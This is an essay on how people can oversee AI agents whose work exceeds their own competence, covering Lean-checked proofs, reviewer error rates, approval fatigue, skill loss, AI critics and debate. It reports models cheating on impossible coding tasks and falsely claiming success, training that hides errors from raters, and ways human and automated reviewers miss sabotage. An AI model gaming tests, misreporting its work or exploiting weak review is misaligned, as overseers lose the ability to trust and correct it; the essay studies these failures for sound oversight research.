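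That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the false statement. It is more dangerous to misstate a theorem so that it is true but weaker than intended. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written with AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 290 results that came with code, and in about 38 of them the code did not include the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture about commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who saw a paper with a Lean file attached, and did not open the file, could easily have thought that the code proved the paper's main theorem.

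For Fermat's Last Theorem, people have to read only a one-line statement that uses powers, addition and whole numbers, all of which experts have carefully defined in Mathlib. A program called a comparator confirmed that the theorem Anthropic's agents proved matched Mathlib's existing version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", the word that lets a Lean author leave a step unproved.

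The classification takes more reading. Its statement is short, but it refers to 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet define. The definitions are in an AI-written library, where Buzzard found about 5,600 lines that a person would have to check to be sure what Axiom had proved. That is about one line for every 7,700 in the proof, and a specialist could probably read them all in a few weeks. By mid-November, however, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

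Buzzard thought the success of Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the definitions were correct. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This is good evidence that the definitions don't leave anything out, but weaker evidence that they don't let too much in. If the definition of a sporadic group accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be easy to prove but worthless.

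People also have to be careful with the explanation that comes with a checked proof, because it may describe a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, whether or not the translation follows the original argument. They compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version and found that the two arguments did not match. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true is reading an argument that Lean never checked. Similarly, an AI agent's closing message can misdescribe how the agent reached a result, even when the result itself has been checked.

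Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a competent person can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as Bastounis's team did.

The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. In July, a false proof produced with AI help got past both the kernel and an outdated copy of an independent checker, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The developers fixed the kernel within days. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that users can now run a proof through several checkers with a single command. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that anything it accepts is consistent, as long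 as ordinary set theory is. The AI model Claude wrote both the checker and that proof, under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner.

An AI-written program, con-leche, now checks AI-written proofs. This is less circular than it sounds, because the older kernel, which people wrote, checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still let a false theorem through, so the developers made a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to exist. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

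### Knowing that a theorem is true

Buzzard wrote in September that mathematicians had learned essentially nothing new about the mathematics from Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. He had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right. His own project was also supposed to produce a guide for exploring the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would write one. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can understand, but says formal proofs may be the only practical way for mathematicians to keep up with what AI produces.

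For Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians have both a Lean proof and an argument that people have followed. Specialists checked Wiles's argument in the 1990s, and the simplified version that Anthropic's agents followed came from an explanation that three mathematicians wrote in 1995. A researcher could safely cite the theorem with only the Lean proof, but someone who has followed the argument can also see which assumptions it needed and try the same method on other problems.

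In September 2026 twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that this understanding is the whole purpose of the subject. In their declaration, which Terence Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost always found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until it could go into a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce true-or-false answers so fast that nobody does this slower work, and that ideas nobody takes up will be lost.

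In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully digested. No one person could absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, he says, even though people wrote it. He sees checked machine proofs as more tools of the same sort. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are too easy on their own profession. Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing results when universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published.

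Nguyen is right that people can use a result without understanding it, but his example is weaker than it looks. No one person understood the whole classification, but each part had somebody who understood it and could answer questions about it. If nobody has read a proof, nobody can answer questions about it. Whether that matters to an overseer depends on what she needs the result for. An engineer who wants to know whether a formula holds can rely on the kernel, but the head of a research institute, who has to decide which problem her agents should work on next, needs somebody who can tell her what the last result means.

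### Questions that have no such test

Most of an overseer's questions are less well defined than a theorem. The payroll manager can usefully compare two hundred payslips with the contracts without reading any code. But this is a spot check, and it will probably miss a mistake that affects three people on unusual contracts. It also can't show that the agent did nothing else. Every payslip would still be correct if the agent had copied the staff's bank details to another company's server.

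Someone could write down exactly what the payroll program must do and have a machine prove that it does it. The hard part is then writing that description, as it was with the sporadic groups, and a company's rules are much harder to specify than a group. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that software is correct only in relation to what its owners have decided, and that many of those decisions appear in neither the code nor its tests. For example, the code and tests may not show why somebody set a limit where it is, or which solution people tried and rejected years ago. A very able agent can infer a lot from code, but it can't infer a decision that left no trace, or know that someone has since reversed a decision.

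Decisions that people write down go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that nearly half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median instruction file that referred to particular files or folders, between 9.5% and 22% of the references pointed to something that did not exist. A broken reference does not always make an instruction wrong, but it suggests that nobody has checked the instructions recently. An agent's work can pass a test based on an outdated rule and still be wrong.

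Gholinejad proposes that people check the decisions, which are few and short, and that machines check every change against them. Mathematicians do much the same when they read a theorem's statement and leave the proof to Lean. But Lean's kernel is a separate program that applies fixed rules, whereas in Gholinejad's system the agent itself does the final review of a change. Gholinejad gives no measurements of how well the proposal works.

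Other results can be tested only after a long wait. The directors could judge a cargo of cloth when it was sold in London, but the effects of permanently fixing Bengal's land tax took decades to appear. Some questions have no agreed answer to test against, so competent judges may disagree even when they have all the evidence. Hobhouse and Hume read the same papers on Sattara, and no count or comparison could have settled whether Carnac was right to depose the Rajah.

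## Review: judging work one could not have done

Suppose a company asks an AI agent whether to replace its payroll program or keep repairing it. The agent reads four years of fault reports, exchanges emails with three suppliers, and returns a twelve-page recommendation to replace it. The task is fuzzy, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and competent judges may disagree about the answer. No proof checker can verify the recommendation, and the company will never learn how the other choice would have turned out, so someone has to read the twelve pages and decide whether to trust them.

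A reviewer usually starts with a rough idea of what good work on the question would contain, and looks for places where the agent's work differs from it. She might ask whether the agent counted the cost of retraining staff, or took a supplier's word for something it could have checked. She then picks out the few judgements the conclusion depends on and considers whether she would have made them. All this relies on her experience of making similar decisions, which is one reason the East India Company benefited when former agents became directors.

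A manager doesn't have to be as good as the agent to judge its work. Judging can be easier than doing, even without a mechanical test. For example, most people who could never write a novel can tell when one is dull, and their boredom largely settles the matter because a novel is meant to please its readers. But a manager who thinks a recommendation for a new payroll program reads well still doesn't know whether the program will work.

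### Why approval may be poor evidence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that people may approve badly wrong work on some fuzzy tasks. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One plan is to give AI agents more and more of this research, so that each generation helps establish whether the next is safe to release. At every step, researchers would combine the results into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues think reviewers could accept a disastrously overconfident assessment even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work.

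They argue first that much of this research is fuzzy. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as how honestly the system answers test questions, and judge how much they can infer about its behaviour elsewhere. Even a task that seems to have a clear standard of success may require such judgements. For example, an agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an unclear result.

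Bowkis and colleagues limit their argument to fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. This is their reply to a possible objection that AI models already do well on fuzzy tasks, such as writing. They say that fuzziness alone is not the problem. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everyone recognises a bus, so people can train a model to recognise one too.

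Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science as evidence that such tasks exist. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They had some reason to believe it, since every other wave they knew of travelled through something. Even so, very able people who wanted the right answer shared this mistaken belief for decades.

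Their other example, about combining evidence, is closer to an overseer's work. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that a new AI system is safe, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how such systems behave, and would have agreed for that reason alone, the last nine add nothing and the odds are only 2 to 1. The reviewer could check each paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident. Agents built from the same model may share many such assumptions, and they can also produce many more papers.

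Human research has these faults too, and science has progressed anyway because later work exposed earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but answer that such correction works well where people can easily test a hypothesis, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. With a powerful AI system, correction might come too late, because a company could rely on a mistaken assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

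How far that answer holds depends on whether people can recover from the first serious failure and learn from it. A company that chose the wrong payroll program can find out over a bad year and replace it. AI developers also learn by releasing gradually stronger systems. Bowkis and colleagues agree that bad behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that methods which work on these models will keep working on systems more capable than people. Nobody has been able to test that yet, so the disagreement is largely about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

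### Training for approval

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' work. This training reduces only the kinds of mistakes that raters notice, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

As an invented example of how this affects review, suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in a thousand pieces of work, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. Reviewers catch 80% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 52 and miss 48. If training then removes 90% of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, 46 remain, of which reviewers catch about 9 and miss about 37.

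The model has improved, and fewer of its mistakes now get past the reviewers. But the number they miss has fallen by less than a quarter, while the number they find has fallen by more than 80%, from 52 to 9. Anyone who judged the model by the mistakes its reviewers found would think it much safer than it is.

The harm would be greater if training turned obvious mistakes into subtle ones. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and other researchers found signs of this. After training on human feedback, their models were no better at the tasks, but people who had a few minutes to check each answer approved more of the wrong ones. Those models are long obsolete, and developers now rely much more on tasks with checkable answers and on ratings from other AI models.

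Newer models have still made misleading claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026, in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Both models have since been overtaken. A reviewer who ran the code would have caught many of these failures, but she could not check work on a fuzzy task this way.

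Human researchers also write to please reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI training pushes models to do this more, which is plausible, since a model may go through far more rounds of rating than any scientist does. But they do not measure the difference, and a scientist's desire for a career may also be a fairly strong pressure.

### Strange mistakes and arguments nobody can follow

AI agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test of whether a model is scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file's name, it can tell what the test is for, which makes the result worthless. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

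She would probably check the next time, though, and an odd mistake can be easier to notice than a familiar one. A better reason for concern is that models can pick up clues in a text that people do not perceive, such as signs of who wrote it, so a reviewer cannot learn to look for them.

The last part of the argument is that the best solutions for very powerful AI may depend on ideas that people cannot understand. Bowkis and colleagues give no example of such an idea. An overseer could also refuse any conclusion whose reasoning she does not understand. That would protect her from bad arguments, but she would reject some good ones too, and a company with less strict competitors might soon abandon the rule.

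None of this establishes that AI research would contain more undetected errors than human research does. Bowkis and colleagues think it probably would, and they propose experiments that could help to find out. In one kind, non-experts would review work that experts are able to judge. The researchers would treat the experts' verdict as correct and use it to count the errors the non-experts missed.

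### How many planted errors experts catch

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a milder experiment, in which the reviewers were themselves experts. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, the quality of the examples and whether the pace suits the intended student. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on ten of these criteria without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores.

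Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that differed by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to check it, but did not mention the tampering. An expert counted as catching a false score if they gave it an agreement rating of 1 or 2.

The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that Dong and colleagues counted as valid, and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off (the gap between the best and worst marks).

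If a company receives a thousand outputs from an AI agent and 5% are wrong, its reviewers would, at these rates, flag 22 of the 50 wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 right ones. They would approve the other 883, of which 28 would be wrong. An approved output would still have a 3.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% before the review. Only 19% of the flagged outputs would be wrong, because the reviewers see so many more right outputs than wrong ones.

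The table gives the same calculation for agents that are wrong more and less often.

| Outputs that are wrong before review | Approved outputs that are wrong | Flagged outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% | 52% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 4% |

As the agent improves, a larger share of the reviewers' objections are mistaken. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, someone who checked every objection would find nothing wrong in about 24 cases out of 25, and might reasonably stop checking them.

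Whether such a review is worthwhile depends on what the company does with the flagged outputs. If it discards them, it loses 95 good outputs to stop 22 bad ones, so it gains only if a bad output does more than about four times as much harm as a good one does good. If a more careful reader checks the flagged outputs again, that reader has 117 to examine instead of a thousand, but won't see the 28 bad outputs that passed the first review.

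The result is worse if the reviewers are outmatched, or if training has left mainly subtle errors. Suppose they catch 29% of the errors, the rate for errors that were two points off, and still object to 10% of the good outputs. An approved output is then wrong 4% of the time. If they caught only 10% of the errors, they would object to good and bad outputs equally often, so their approval would be no evidence that an output was good.

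More reviewers would help a great deal if they missed different errors. If twelve reviewers each missed 56% of errors independently, all twelve would miss a given error less than one time in a thousand. But one of the biology videos contained a real mistake about when a cell copies its DNA, and all twelve experts accepted the explanation when they scored it alone. One commented that they did not know enough biology to judge. More reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge would have changed little.

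When Dong and colleagues compared scores with the experts' consensus, the AI was about as accurate as the median expert, so these experts were not outmatched. The researchers also left out planted errors that a viewer could detect only with outside knowledge. An overseer of a more skilled agent has a harder job in both respects.

The study was small, though, and errors are hard to define on fuzzy tasks. The experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, and a single researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided which scores were right. The catch rate changed little when the right answers were set in different ways, but it could easily be very different on another task. Experts who had to sign for the result might also have checked more carefully.

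### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that accepted far more AI work without more of it visibly going wrong, which is surprising if reviewers miss this much. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer had accepted into the company's programs.

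He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. Comparisons with colleagues who did not use AI in the same months suggest that a developer's own use of AI raised their output by about 50%. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the study cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

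Human review did not keep up with the company's output. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as before with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers came to cover 84% of changes. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without commenting as before.

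Even so, the share of changes that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next week or two.

Software developers usually undo a change quickly if it stops customers from logging in or makes a page fail to load. The company's record is therefore good evidence that greatly increasing AI-written code and greatly reducing human reading did not cause a wave of obvious failures. It also supports the view that iteration corrects mistakes, at least where there are automatic tests and thousands of users to complain.

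Reversions say less about mistakes that nobody notices. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets out the arithmetic for any institution that reviews submitted work. If V is the number of outputs, p the chance that one contains an error and d the chance that somebody detects it, the institution sees

V · p · d

errors and misses V · p · (1 − d). Suppose that 4% of a thousand changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults. They will undo 20 changes. If 8% are faulty and people notice a quarter, they will again undo 20, but the number of unnoticed faults will have risen from 20 to 60. A steady rate of reversions can thus mean that the code is as good as ever or that fewer people are looking at it. At this company, fewer people were looking at it.

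Much of the AI-written code was also less than six months old when the data ended, because AI's share of the changes rose most steeply after November 2025. Some faults take longer than that to appear, such as payroll errors that show up only at the end of the tax year. Developers may also repair an old fault with a new change instead of undoing the original one, particularly once other changes depend on it.

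He and colleagues mention several of these limits. They add that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written, and that reversions do not measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out problems that appear more slowly. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, which showed the largest gains.

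### Approval fatigue

The silent approvals at this company fit a pattern that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as approval fatigue. When an agent asks permission, a conscientious user reads the first few requests with care. After forty requests that were all fine, she has good reason to expect the next one to be fine too, so she gives it less attention and approves it to get on with her work, even though it could delete the customer records.

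The user wants the agent to finish her task, but she is also responsible for stopping it if necessary. To judge a request properly, she may need to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the command would affect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that most current tools show her the agent's stream of activity and leave her to piece this together. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before making their own.

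Human reviewers now also comment less on other people's code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code changes in public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on changes that showed signs of AI use as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without such signs. People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, much the same share as before.

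These figures suggest that reviewers paid less attention, but they don't prove it, because fewer comments per line could also mean that the code was better or more repetitive. The fall on both kinds of change may mean that reviewers are reading everything more quickly, or that AI wrote more of the second kind than anyone could detect. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person and an AI had made a change together, contributors to the open-source projects studied usually closed it without any explicit review.

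Patent offices provide older evidence of how having less time affects review. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because these examiners had become more experienced.

### Losing the skill to review

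A tired reviewer may recover after a night's sleep, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets. The operator is then least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same now applies to people who supervise AI agents. A payroll manager who no longer calculates anyone's pay may gradually lose the feel for figures that would have helped her notice something was wrong.

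A competence gap can therefore open even if the agent stays the same. The Company's directors had a similar problem when their experience of India was twelve years out of date, but they had at least learned the work before they stopped doing it. Someone whose career begins with supervising agents may never learn it.

The best evidence for this concerns beginners. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, some of them with AI help. Those with AI help ended up worse at explaining the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average were not much faster. Code reviewers need very similar skills. But the experiments tested people on something new to them, so they do not show how quickly an experienced programmer forgets what she already knows.

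Many reviewers are also starting to depend on AI to understand what they review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they had used AI to understand a code change or guide their review of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Reviewers' fatigue could also change how agents behave. If a developer trains agents on approvals as though each one indicated good work, the training will reward whatever tired reviewers accept, such as a confident summary or a plan that is easy to skim. The next model would produce more of these, making it even easier for reviewers to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not observed a complete instance, though each step has some support. A developer could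 break the loop by checking approvals against what later happened.

Some people think these worries will pass, because users learned how far to trust search engines and may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives a person results to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in a plan that is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The first reply is convincing, but the second is harder to assess because most studies of skill loss are recent and short.

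### Making review count

Mitchell and colleagues recommend ways to keep reviewers alert. A reviewer can write down her own view before she sees the agent's. An employer can rotate reviewers, give them breaks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and choose people who do not benefit from a quick approval. It can also plant errors to test reviewers, as Dong and colleagues did.

Planting errors in the work under review would let an overseer measure how many errors reviewers catch, where she now has only an impression. If they caught 70% of the planted errors in spring and 40% in autumn, something would plainly need to change. But an employer can plant only errors that somebody on the staff knows how to make and recognise. The test is therefore good for detecting fatigue, and much less useful for learning about mistakes that nobody on the staff could recognise. It is also a form of workplace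 surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could misuse the results to rank employees.

Another way to save attention is to ask for it less often. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies from start to finish. In one version, the agents worked without interruption. In the other, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method and the final paper. Independent experts found a critical failure in 72 of the 100 uninterrupted runs and in 16 of the 100 runs with these controls.

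Human approval caused only part of this. In a smaller experiment, Zhu and colleagues switched each feature on and off separately and ran each combination twenty times.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code for data and statistics | 45% failed | 70% failed |

The differences are all in the same direction, but with so few runs, the separate effect of human approval could still be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also counted a run as a success if the researcher stopped it because of a flaw. In the main experiment, the experts found the causal reasoning inadequate in 35 of the 100 controlled runs, more than twice the number counted as failures. The researchers at the gates therefore seem to have helped mainly by stopping bad papers from going out, and less by improving them.

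In one run, the agents wanted to measure how China's rural health insurance affected inflammation by comparing insured villagers with people in cities. A standard check showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the insurance began, so the comparison could not isolate its effect. Early drafts understated the problem, and the researcher refused to approve the paper. A trained economist would know what the failed check meant, but someone without that training could have read the same draft and approved it.

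Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this understanding. In their "comprehension audits", independent experts would choose a piece of an AI company's research and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could.

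A fairly small number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since the chance that all 17 projects pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%. If only one project in twenty would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. No AI company has tried this yet, and the grading would itself be a fuzzy task.

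Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to understand the design, the code and the reasons for each main decision, whoever or whatever did the work. A team would fail the audit if its agents had relied on mathematics that none of the staff knew. Staff are not expected to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet do that fully.

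## Using other AI systems to read the record

The East India Company's directors eventually hired clerks who could judge what the directors could not, and an overseer of AI agents can get similar help from another AI system. Most methods of scalable oversight use this kind of help. The second system may find evidence for the overseer, point out faults in the agent's work, or argue against the agent while the overseer judges. Developers can also build a chain in which each model supervises one slightly stronger than itself.

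An AI reader is most obviously useful when there are more logs than overseers can read, because it can go through every one. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes Docent, a tool from the AI oversight organisation Transluce. A user gives Docent a large set of logs and a loose description of a behaviour, such as telling people what they want to hear. Docent turns the description into detailed criteria for deciding which logs show the behaviour. Experts can then check the criteria, which are far shorter than the logs.

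A competence gap is harder to close, because an overseer who can't judge the agent's work may not be able to judge an AI reader's account of it either. The form of the help therefore matters a lot.

### Helping a person to read

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared several kinds of help with judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict on each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the checker's confidence by how many runs agreed with that verdict.

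The checker was right 87.7% of the time. People hired through a website were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several voted. But on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the checker's runs agreed, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to the people and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The people improved the result despite being less accurate overall, because agreement among the checker's runs showed which sentences to give them.

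The researchers then gave people help with the 280 sentences. When people saw the search results and quotations that the checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. When they also saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on it too much. As people got more practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and some of the more suggestive kinds of help made them less accurate.

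These people probably lacked time and practice more than competence. Careful human raters had supplied the correct answers, and someone who reads the right web page can usually tell whether it supports a sentence. But a payroll manager who sees the right twenty lines of code may still be unable to tell whether they are wrong.

Pairing a person with an AI also adds less as the AI improves. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on two sets of questions than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that individuals did better with help from CriticGPT, a 2024 model that finds faults in other models' work, but that a person and CriticGPT together did no better than CriticGPT alone.

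### Faults that a weaker reader can check

An AI critic can turn a question the overseer can't answer into one she can. Suppose the payroll manager can't tell whether an agent's repair to the payroll program is sound, but a critic reports that it pays part-time staff twice for some bank holidays and names an employee affected. She can check this with one payslip and one contract, without having to trust the critic. If the critic reports no faults, she has nothing to check and must rely on its skill and honesty.

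The critic may not need to be as capable as the agent. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that criticism from weaker models improved the answers of stronger ones, and argues that a weak supervisor can give useful criticism without being able to solve or judge the whole task.

How much a critic misses still matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting information a careful reader would need. The best model, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the weakest system caught 30. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93.

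No system caught the other seven errors, which were all omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's assurance that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged the gap. AI readers seem to miss what has been left out, like anyone who judges from a file that somebody else put together, as the directors did over Sattara.

The best model also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, but caught only about seven planted errors in each. Some of the other comments may describe real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. An overseer would have to sort through all 51, and if she can't tell the good ones from the bad, she lacks the skill to judge the review, just as she lacked the skill to judge the paper.

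*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) did check whether AI reviewers' criticisms were right. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI agents given the same manuscripts. A criticism counted as fully useful if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met this standard, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2% against 92.3%), but a larger share of its correct criticisms were significant.

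This comparison probably makes the AI look better than it was, because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to leave out minor points, while the human reviewers could list as many as they liked. In total, the scientists rated the top-rated human reviewers' criticisms fully useful 544 times and GPT-5.2's 259 times. An author would have got about twice as much useful advice from the human reviewer, but also more advice that wasn't useful.

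Kim and colleagues also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. For example, the AI reviewers often did not know the conventions of a narrow field, or lost track of material spread over several long files. But about a quarter of their criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and more than 80% of those were correct. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full transcripts of research projects identified fewer of the faults than the best AI auditors did, although the difference may be due to chance.

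### Debate before a weaker judge

A critic can also be wrong or invent a fault, so it makes sense to let the agent reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a debate in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

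In one of their examples, Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would include every objection and reply, which is far too much for a person to read. The debate follows a single line of argument, with each opponent attacking what they think is the other's weakest point.

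A novice Go player can't tell whether a strong program's move is good. But if two copies of the program play the rest of the game against each other, the novice can count the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues also give an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds the range contains a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to add up pairs of figures and test one number, while Bob has to know which half is wrong each time.

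Irving and colleagues proved that a debate of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class that interactive proofs can also check, if both sides play perfectly. They did not take this as proof that debate works with human judges. A judge may cling to a false belief whatever Bob says. Many conclusions also rest on several weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that focuses on one of them may not show how strong they are together.

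### What the honest side needs in order to win

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With real models, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into hard pieces. The honest debater may correctly identify the conclusion as false and still lose, because it can't identify which piece is wrong.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing. But a debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For example, an agent that repaired a payroll program would have to explain every part of the code.

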